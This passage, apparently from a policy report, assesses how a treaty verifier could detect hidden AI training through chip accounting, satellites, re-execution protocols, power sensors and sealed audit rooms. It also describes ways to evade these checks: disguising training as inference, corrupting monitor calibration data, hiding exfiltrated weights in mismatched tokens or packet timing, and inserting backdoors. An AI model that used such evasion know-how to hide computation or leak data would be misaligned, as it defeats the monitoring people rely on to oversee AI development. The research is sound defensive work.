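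The draft treaty's 16-chip limit on unregistered clusters partly solves this. At the speed assumed here, a 16-chip cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The verifier therefore cannot use chip accounts to enforce the rule that developers need approval for runs between those two sizes, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as reports from insiders.

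### How many chips would stay missing

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by counting chips alone, a verifier would have to account for all but about one chip in 700. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to account for all but one in 70,000.

Nobody expects to find every chip. Even by Scott Alexander's figure in Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would miss 1.5% of existing chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a slightly lower figure from the plan's own text, in which about 1% of past sales go untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners had retired old chips. In the plan, investigators later find half of the untraced chips in data centres identified from satellite images. The two governments then offer cash and legal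 amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

Applied to the stock at the end of 2025, the estimates leave a great deal of computing power unaccounted for:

| Share untracked | H100-equivalents | Time to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 10 days |

These times assume that all the missing chips still work and that a single violator holds them and can use them together. In reality, many would be broken or scattered among small owners. But a government could finish a 10²⁶ run within 100 days with less than a third of even the smallest total, and chip accounting alone would not stop it from gathering that many.

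A covert project limited to 300,000 H100-equivalents could still be well behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that each of the five leading American developers was using between 615,000 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The covert project would have had about half as much computing power as the smallest of them, and it would have needed most of that for experiments, as other developers do. This lag matters more for Plan A, which lets monitored developers keep growing, than for the draft treaty, under which a project with 300,000 hidden chips might be the largest in the world.

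The stock has grown since then. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, which implies that the total slightly more than doubles each year. At that rate, the total would now be over 40 million. If 1.5% of it were untracked, that would be more than 600,000 H100-equivalents.

Public data cannot show whether 1% of the chips are missing. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they leave out smaller manufacturers. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI thinks only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming that installation takes three months. The remaining 4 million are more than ten times the number expected to go missing under Plan A, so a verifier would need the manufacturers' own records and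 would have to follow chips through warehouses and ports.

### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are a real-world test of how many chips can escape notice. Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's AI compute.

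Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. In the largest case, prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI separately estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch AI combined to produce its final figure.

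The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both rely heavily on guesses about unreported cases. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. It based its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Smugglers thus seem to have moved about twice the share of chips that Alexander expects Plan A to miss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because reselling smuggled chips is legal in China. Under a deal, the Chinese government would have to help find the chips, and many owners would probably register theirs to avoid punishment. However, if the government wanted a covert project, smuggled chips would be useful to it, because the sales records do not lead to their current owners.

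Current checks are also patchy. One order of 2,400 chips for Chinese customers was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. American officials have also tracked some shipments to see whether they ended up in China, according to *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025).

### The covert-project model

AI Futures Project modelled how much computing power China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumed that China would competently divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States would competently carry out its side of the plan. The estimate was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range). American intelligence might still strongly suspect a violation.

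The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later. The story uses a smaller hidden project of about 500,000, or one chip in 400. The group expects this project to progress slowly because it has so little compute.

To win, the covert project would have to stay hidden and progress quickly enough to overtake everyone else. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. The chance of detection could still be well below 90%. For example, if the project had a 50% chance of staying hidden and, in that case, a 15% chance of progressing fast enough, its chance of winning would be 7.5%.

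One reader objected that China could benefit without winning, because the deal would slow American progress whether or not the covert project succeeded. The objection is fair, because the calculation counts only outright victory as a reward. A fuller calculation would also include what China would lose if caught, such as the data centres it had built abroad.

The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and that it remains very uncertain. It also thinks hidden projects would be much more worrying if governments made the deal after AI had begun to speed up AI research. Its confidence that no covert project would survive to 2040 comes partly from technology that does not yet exist in reliable form, including lie detectors. Without this technology, the group still thinks detection is very likely, but is less sure. A reader who favoured destroying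 chip factories estimated that, if they were destroyed, espionage would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. None of these estimates comes from a test in which one team hid chips and another looked for them.

### Satellites, electricity and spies

A large data centre has cooling equipment, an electrical substation and often its own transmission lines, all of which satellites can photograph. Infrared cameras can detect its heat even when the building looks ordinary. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful for smaller ones. Electricity monitoring also works only for the largest sites, while sales records and whistleblowers remain useful down to clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

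Satellites would be a good check on a 10²⁶ limit if a violator kept 29,000 chips together, but a poor one on a 10²⁴ limit, because 290 chips could fit in an ordinary building. Even a large stock becomes harder to see when its owner divides it. All 300,000 chips would draw about 400 megawatts in one place, but only about 4 megawatts per site if split equally among 100 sites.

Even an underground data centre would need power. Burying its transmission lines would take a long time, and satellites would probably detect the construction. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to confirm that nobody had turned them into data centres. Inspections require the host country's consent, so a rival acting alone might suspect a hidden data centre but be unable to confirm it.

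Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of records. If a country imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, investigators can look for the payments and the companies that received the chips. A state that makes its own chips would leave fewer such traces, but it would still need electricity and staff. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help, and that the Commerce Department track American chip sales.

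People may be the best source of information about smaller sites. Even a secretive project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, partly because they think governments would sign their proposed treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread.

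But a government, unlike a bank, can isolate its staff and punish their families. Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to contact the verifier themselves. Interviews help at declared sites, where inspectors know whom to interview, and some of those employees might also know about an undeclared site.

### Scattered training and falling requirements

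During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, which is much slower between distant sites than inside one building. Better training methods reduce how much data they have to exchange. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might then carry out a large run together. They expect a ban on large runs to make this more common, since a violator would have reason to accept the inefficiency. Limits on the data entering and leaving a declared data centre could keep its chips out of such a run, but would not affect hidden sites.

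According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale by July 2026, using specialised AI chips in different places. If "frontier" means a run the size of Grok 4's, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit but half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. A verifier enforcing a stricter limit can therefore count less on finding all the chips in one place.

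Falling compute requirements have a similar effect. If they continued to fall by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take about 9,600 after one year and 360 after four. To prevent the same model, the verifier would then have to search almost as widely as a 10²⁴ limit requires now. Newer chips add to the problem because each one can do more computation. One of Google's recent chips does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so a registry has to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

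Old hidden chips would also become more useful as training methods improved, although they would eventually wear out. Neither Plan A's growing stock of monitored chips nor the draft treaty's restrictions on research would make a small hidden cluster easier to find. Chip accounting therefore seems most useful for gaining time, and how much depends on how quickly training methods improve.

### What would settle the question

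An audited inventory of past chip sales would be the most useful evidence. Auditors could draw serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' records, trace each chip to a rack or a scrapyard, and publish the share they failed to find. If 1% were missing, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give a result between 0.8% and 1.2%. The auditors would need a larger sample if chips went missing in whole batches, which may happen because companies sell them that way. Even a rough result would show whether Plan A's 1% or the 3% suggested by smuggling is closer to the truth. Governments could start in friendly countries without a treaty.

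The audit would not find chips that a factory never recorded. To measure that risk, inspectors would have to compare a factory's wafer supplies and production logs with the number of chips it reported.

Governments could also test their ability to find hidden sites. One team would set up or select data centres of different sizes, and another, without knowing where they were, would search for them using satellites, electricity data and purchase records. Repeated trials would show how often searchers find a site with 1,000 chips and how many factories they mistake for data centres. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar exercises, in which experts try to defeat a verification system.

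## Can a training run be checked in a known data centre?

An inspector can count the AI chips in a data centre and read their serial numbers, but cannot see whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips do both. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the calculations the chips perform. Most proposals for obtaining it are based on a 2023 protocol in which the developer records its training in detail and the verifier repeats parts of it.

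### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a protocol that begins with the chips, each of which holds part of the model's weights in its memory during training. At random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies those weights to the operator's storage and saves a short fingerprint of the copy where the operator cannot alter it. The timing must be random because an operator who knew it could load different weights just beforehand.

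The developer keeps a training record with the run's settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the model saved at intervals (checkpoints). At first the verifier receives only fingerprints of this material.

Inspectors then examine a random selection of chips. They confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For every fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to the fingerprinted weights. A false record would be hard to invent, because a snapshot of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers and a different training run would almost certainly have produced different ones.

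Finally, the verifier tests the record by picking a few checkpoints, repeating the training from each one to the next, and comparing the results with what the developer saved. The verifier does this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. If the record is genuine, the verifier can use it to check whether the developer followed the rule, for example by adding up the FLOP or searching the data for prohibited material.

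Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 30 days occupies about 3,800 H100s at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000, there is a 3.8% chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, and a 95% chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot that month. Examining a little over 60 chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 13,300 of the same operator's chips each year.

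Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA employs, could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The world's stock has probably passed that total already, and the number of inspections grows with the stock.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security, and many chips already sold lack the necessary features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect which it was doing. Researchers had already forged training records that passed an earlier version of the re-running test. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped, but requiring every run to start from weights generated by an agreed formula would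 prevent this.

Requiring the developer to commit to its data before training starts would help, because the developer could not yet know which weights the chips would save. But in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts become its training data, so the developer has nothing to commit to beforehand. This gap has become more serious as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

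Later researchers have changed most of the steps:

| Step in the 2023 protocol | Later alternative | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chip saves snapshots of the weights | Devices outside the chip record its traffic or power use | Nobody has shown that this works in a large data centre |
| The developer provides fingerprints of its training record | The developer seals a fingerprint of every step before learning which steps the verifier will choose | A sealed record can still be false or incomplete |
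| The verifier repeats segments and accepts a close match | The verifier requires exactly the same numbers | Exact repetition can slow training, and the demonstrations used fairly small models |

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Shavit accepted a close match because two honest repetitions of a training run rarely agree exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processing units, and the way it divides them varies between chips. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so the differences between the two runs grow.

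Cheating can go undetected if it stays within the discrepancy a verifier tolerates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this problem for inference, where the verifier runs a model again with the same settings and counts the tokens, or pieces of words, that come out differently. Someone smuggling data out of the data centre could choose those tokens to encode it. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each could carry up to 17 bits. If 1% of a trillion tokens failed to match, they could carry about 21 gigabytes, enough for the weights of a small model.

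The AI company Gensyn eliminated the discrepancies by rewriting the basic operations so that every machine adds numbers in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s. They published the data, the code and a fingerprint of every step, so anyone can repeat any step on a single consumer machine and should get the same numbers down to the last bit. Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, which a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would be very unlikely to accept.

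A verifier could probably avoid much of that overhead by using the same kind of chip as the developer, since Donaghy and colleagues incurred it mainly to make different kinds of hardware agree. Common AI software already has a mode that gives identical results every time on the same machine. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. In its system, a company that trains a model for a client seals its records before a random draw decides which steps the auditor will repeat. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, a random audit exposed a false report of how much one step had changed the model. Checks aimed at particular steps exposed false error figures and skipped steps.

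Xia and colleagues tested only fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), and only a form that adjusts a small set of added weights. Their auditor also sees the model and the data, whereas rival states would want a sealed audit or a cryptographic proof. Still, the results suggest that the rounding problem can be solved, at least when the developer plans for the check from the start.

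### How many checks are enough

A verifier cannot practically repeat all of the training, so it has to draw conclusions from a sample. If a share p of the developer's records is false, n independent random checks will all miss the false records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one false record, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance.

The verifier can also use the formula to put an upper limit on p, the false share. If n checks find nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 5%. For a thousand clean checks, that limit is about 0.3%.

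The formula does not include the total number of records, so ruling out a given share of false records takes no more checks at a huge site than at a small one. However, the same forbidden run is a smaller share of a larger site's work. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s can complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP disguised in their records would be about 0.3% of that. If each record covered the same amount of computation, about 1,050 checks would have a 95% chance of hitting the run. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the verifier would need about 105,000 checks for the same chance.

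All this assumes that the developer fixes its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, that the choice is random, and that a check always detects a false record. If checks detected only half of the false records, the verifier would need twice as many checks. The rule also does not cover work that the developer never recorded.

Sampling is a poor way to detect small changes with large effects. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can insert a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If those examples affected one training step in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 steps would have a 3% chance of including an affected step. A verifier worried about secret loyalties would have to repeat nearly every step or find other evidence.

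Even 3,000 checks could take a lot of computing for a frontier model. If a run the size of Grok 4's consisted of 100,000 steps, repeating 3,000 of them would occupy about 4,300 H100s for 100 days. The verifier would need still more computing because developers do not save the whole model after every step, so each check has to start from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, as in the files Gensyn released, 3,000 random checks would repeat roughly two-thirds of the run. The developer could save checkpoints more often, but for a large model each one may take terabytes of storage. Checking smaller pieces, such as one chip's contribution to a step, might take less computing if the developer had also committed to those intermediate results.

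Xia and colleagues tried to save work by checking suspicious steps more often, such as those where the developer reported an unusual jump in the model's error. In two cases where the developer had secretly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, this reduced the time needed for a complete audit by 49% and 67%. When the developer had skipped steps instead, those steps looked much less suspicious, and in one case the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. An auditor does not know how a developer will cheat, and a careful cheat would make its reports look ordinary. Random checks should therefore remain the core of any audit that has to work against a hostile government.

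### Work that the developer never recorded

A developer could keep perfect records of a permitted run and train a forbidden model on other chips in the same building. Scher and Thiergart would therefore have operators keep a register of everything their chips do, so that the verifier could repeat any entry in a data centre that both sides trusted. The verifier would still need a way to notice missing entries. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could provide it:

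| Layer | What it could detect | Does it fit existing hardware? | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which program the chip ran, and with which model and data | Insecure chips may need replacing | Confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, and recognising disguised programs |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Some versions do, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Establishing from the traffic that the chips did nothing else |
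| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Activity of the wrong kind, or more computation than the records explain | Probably | Predicting how much power honest work should use, and detecting code or data made to fool re-execution |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the three layers, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that whistleblowers and interviews would add separate evidence. No layer is complete yet, and they expect that determined violators could get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

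Features built into the chip could leave the smallest margin of error, because they are closest to the calculation. Some are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. But the verifier would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the owner could tamper with the chip, which sits in the owner's building.

Taps avoid this by recording the data outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting a data centre's traffic using a gateway for every cable to the outside world. A sender could hide messages in the timing of the data packets or in unused parts of their labels, so the gateway changes both before letting the packets through. A passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that the verifier gets only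 fingerprints. The designers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they had not built one when they published the design in June 2026.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the result of a secret calculation out of the building, but it cannot prevent the calculation itself. This would be less useful if the operator could use a secretly trained model on site, for example to improve the next model. The designers suggest adding taps between the chips to capture the numbers the chips exchange during training.

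In a cruder method called compute accounting, the verifier uses sensors to measure power use, estimates from it how much computation the chips performed, and compares the estimate with the total in the records. But chips never reach their theoretical peak, and an operator can exaggerate how inefficient its work was. If 100,000 H100s reach 40% of their peak for 100 days and the operator declares 35%, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes unreported, which is more than 40 times the upper limit in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. Compute accounting could therefore expose a large fraud but would be much too imprecise to enforce a strict limit by itself.

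### What power measurements reveal

Power use also has a pattern, and researchers have made more progress in recognising it. Several of the experiments used an Nvidia H200 chip that the engineering company Amodo Design has fitted with measuring equipment and makes available to researchers.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around that chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip briefly draws less current when it updates the weights, a step that never happens during inference.

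They then disguised training as inference in four ways, such as mixing in decoy questions. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The program was tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, and for three of the four it detected at least 99% of the recordings. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, and the program detected only 48% to 88% of those recordings. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in current raised this to at least 98%.

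Nvidia chips report their own power use, temperature and activity, and these readings can reveal training without an external probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98% accuracy in identifying training from nine such readings, taken once a second, but a detection rate of 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. A more serious problem is that the operator's own software collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones. A company could use the readings to monitor its customers, but a rival state would need its own probe.

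Both methods learned from examples of training and are weaker against disguises that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built a monitor that learned only from the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson tried five disguises on the same Amodo Design equipment, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

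By the rule of 3/n, 188 successes without a miss would put the miss rate below about 1.6%, but only for episodes like these on this chip. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million weights, and the simulated cheat did not adapt its disguise to the monitor. If the true false alarm rate were one per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as they should during a large training run.

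The operator could also corrupt the recordings the monitor learns from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and still raised no alarm on declared work. It also still caught almost all undisguised training, so testing it with that did not expose the fault. Leaving a type of permitted work out of the recordings was less dangerous in the simplest case, because the monitor then raised alarms almost constantly, which made the fault obvious. The verifier could reduce the risk by repeating the calculations that the operator says the chip performed during the recording.

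Attaching a probe to every chip would be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that instead uses one meter on the building's power supply. The chips in a large training run stop to exchange results about once a second, which gives the building's power use a regular rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of openly conducted training, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

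The best disguise varied the amount of work between exchanges. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected 87% of such runs within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In a small real experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computation. A violator who used it would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time, and the extra computation would make the run harder to hide from compute accounting.

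These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, so they show that the method is promising but not that it works in a real building. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger an alarm, so an alarm is a reason to demand records but does not prove a violation.

Neither kind of sensor can tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. The sensors are most useful at sites where the operator has declared that no training takes place. A developer that trains models at a site every day could hide a forbidden run among the permitted ones, so the verifier would have to rely on taps, re-execution and compute accounting. An agreement could make the sensors more useful by requiring developers to keep training and inference in separate data centres.

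### Testing the checks against real cheats

Confidential computing on Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips can already support some checks, on a limited scale and for computations that are not very sensitive. Before the most valuable models could be checked, both sides would have to invest heavily in secure data centres and new equipment. Harack and colleagues expected this to take only a few years, even on pessimistic assumptions. If governments began building these tools soon, an agreement signed in five years could therefore rely on much better ones than an agreement signed in 2027.

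It may be easier to start with inference, because the weights stay fixed and the verifier can repeat an answer without reconstructing a long history. A contributor to the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommends verifying inference first and auditing finished models until the checks on training are ready. If the verifier could confirm that most of a site's chips were serving customers, few would be left for secret training. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known demonstration good enough to slow training substantially in this way.

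The consortium that the Institute for Progress has recommended could supply the missing evidence. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would lead it together with industry. The consortium would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, provide test hardware to government, companies and nonprofits, and run prize competitions with philanthropic money. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would support longer-term work. There are already people who could compete for the prizes. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop with about 40 participants, and FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together more than 100 in May 2026.

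A contest inside the test data centre would be the most informative. One team would run ordinary declared work and, on days it chose in secret, try to train a forbidden model. It would know how the detectors worked and could change how it hid the training after each attempt. The other team would try to detect these runs using only the records, taps and sensors that a real verifier would have. The organisers should publish how many hidden runs the second team missed, how often it raised false alarms, how much the checks slowed honest work, and how much extra computation the first team needed to hide its runs.

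The rule of 3/n also gives the number of trials the contest would need. If the verifiers caught 30 out of 30 hidden runs, their miss rate against those methods of cheating would probably be below 10%. To show that it was below 1%, they would have to catch 300 in a row. Most of the trials would have to be much shorter than a real frontier run, so the organisers would also need a few long ones to test whether a violator could avoid detection by spreading the work thinly over time.

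## Can the check be made without exposing secrets?

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. So even a developer that has followed every rule has a good reason to refuse an inspection.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each state needs enough access to be confident that the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in an attack. If one state needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons. One of their cases is Iraq, whose government feared after the 1991 Gulf War that inspections would leave it more exposed to an American attack.

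At Votkinsk, inspectors learned what they needed to know, and little else, from two measurements of a rocket stage. Data centres are much harder to check, because the same chips may be used to answer customers' questions, simulate new drugs and analyse satellite photographs for an army. The verifier has to account for all of this work to confirm that none of it is a forbidden training run. The customers' records contain personal and business information, and the army's could reveal what it is watching. Exempting military work would protect the army's secrets, but a government could then do forbidden training in the exempt part of the building.

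A leak could also do more harm than it did with missiles, because a copy of a model's weights, unlike a photograph of a missile, gives whoever obtains it the thing itself.

### Cankaya's sealed room

Naci Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes how two hostile governments might check a data centre without either seeing the other's secrets. When a customer sends a question to a group of a few hundred AI chips, the question and the answer travel through a monitored fibre-optic cable. A splitter made of fused glass strands sends a copy of the light to the verifier's network tap, which has simple fixed circuits and no software to hack. The tap turns the data into short fingerprints and sends only these out of the building.

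As in the fingerprinting gateway, a second splitter lets the developer check what the tap sends by calculating the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic. A dishonest tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the developer's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back into light, and sends it on at times the tap does not control. The verifier also gets a copy of this cleaned signal to confirm that the developer has not changed the fingerprints.

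The developer keeps the original data. The verifier can pick fingerprints at random at any time, and the developer must then feed the matching data into a sealed room in the same data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the question and answer, checks them against the fingerprints and repeats the calculation. It then applies the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.

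No information leaves the room unless the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the verifier receives only the list of fingerprints they checked. If they find a violation, the verifier may also learn which fingerprints belong to the suspicious data. A developer that cannot produce the matching data fails the check immediately. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, people have to investigate, because the cause may be a technical fault.

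The table shows who has to trust each part:

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both can take samples apart in a laboratory |
| Network tap | The verifier | The developer recalculates every fingerprint |
| Equipment that cleans the outgoing signal | The developer | The verifier compares the signal before and after |
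| Small control computer in each cluster | The side that owns it | Nothing leaves without the other clusters' agreement |
| Fast AI chips that repeat the calculation | Nobody | The control computer withholds the answer the developer claimed, so the chip cannot simply copy it |

Both sides have to trust the building's security, since running a cable around the tap would defeat it. Cankaya proposes monitoring everyone who enters and using sensors to detect radio signals and sound.

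Small leaks from the developer's servers may be tolerable, because at a thousand bits per second a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the developer's secrets there and even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold as few as three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

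One leak is hard to stop completely. The verifier could program its cluster to send a signal by returning a wrong verdict. Nothing would leave the room, but the verifier would notice the silence and learn one bit from each such fault. Cankaya would therefore have the two sides agree on how many faults to accept before investigating.

The design suits inference much better than training. During inference, a group of a few hundred chips can hold the whole model, so most of the heavy traffic stays inside the group. The traffic on the monitored cable includes the questions and answers, which an auditor can interpret. In a large training run, chips throughout the data centre constantly exchange long lists of numbers, so the verifier would have to treat the whole data centre as one group or tap the much faster links between the chips. Engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters would work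 reliably on those links, and any device that delayed the traffic would slow the training.

Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Engineers have not yet built some of the necessary parts, including a hard-wired device to remove hidden messages from the data centre's own traffic.

### Sealed chips and jointly vetted buildings

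Confidential computing would replace the sealed room with protection inside the chip. The customer encrypts a question, and only the program inside a protected machine can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that program, and an auditor can compare the certificate with a fingerprint of the published code. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) adds that public logs can preserve these certificates, so an auditor can later check which program was running on a particular day.

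A certificate signed by the chip is convenient for a company and its customers, but it still requires trust. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the user has to rely on the chip maker's secret keys and built-in software, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that no American agency could make an Nvidia chip sign a false certificate.

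There is also some recent evidence of leaks. A security researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and waited for someone to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which Miller says runs only on confidential computing. Confidential-computing providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three is more than their share. A secret can leak from the software around the protected hardware without anyone defeating the hardware itself, but a secure chip does not help customers if their questions leak elsewhere.

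Two governments could instead vet a building together, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. Each would watch the construction, take apart a random sample of the equipment, and post guards around the clock. Developers would bring their models there for examination, so the governments could concentrate their guards and experts in one place.

The difficulty is that both sides would have to watch every stage of the work. In 1985 the United States stopped construction of its new embassy in Moscow because the Soviet Union had hidden listening devices in the structure. Developers would also have to move their weights out of their own buildings. Cankaya therefore leans towards a sealed room in each data centre, but acknowledges that every extra room is another place where secrets could leak.

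Cankaya describes a similar but smaller system, CIVET, which nuclear scientists built to analyse measurements of a nuclear warhead. It uses simple hardware and software that both sides developed together, and inspectors learn only whether the warhead passes. A jointly vetted data centre could use the same principle, but its computers would have to be powerful enough to run a frontier model, and powerful chips are much harder to examine for tampering.

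### An AI inspector that forgets

Human inspectors can understand documents that a simple program cannot, but nobody can make them forget what they read. An AI inspector could read a developer's files in the sealed room and answer an agreed question, and the operators could then wipe its memory. Every inspection would start from the same saved copy of the AI.

The other side needs some assurance that the wipe was complete. One method is to fill the machine's entire memory with random data and then demand pieces of it at short notice. Any old file still in memory would take up space needed for the random data, so the machine would eventually fail to produce a requested piece. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for their disks. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun early experiments.

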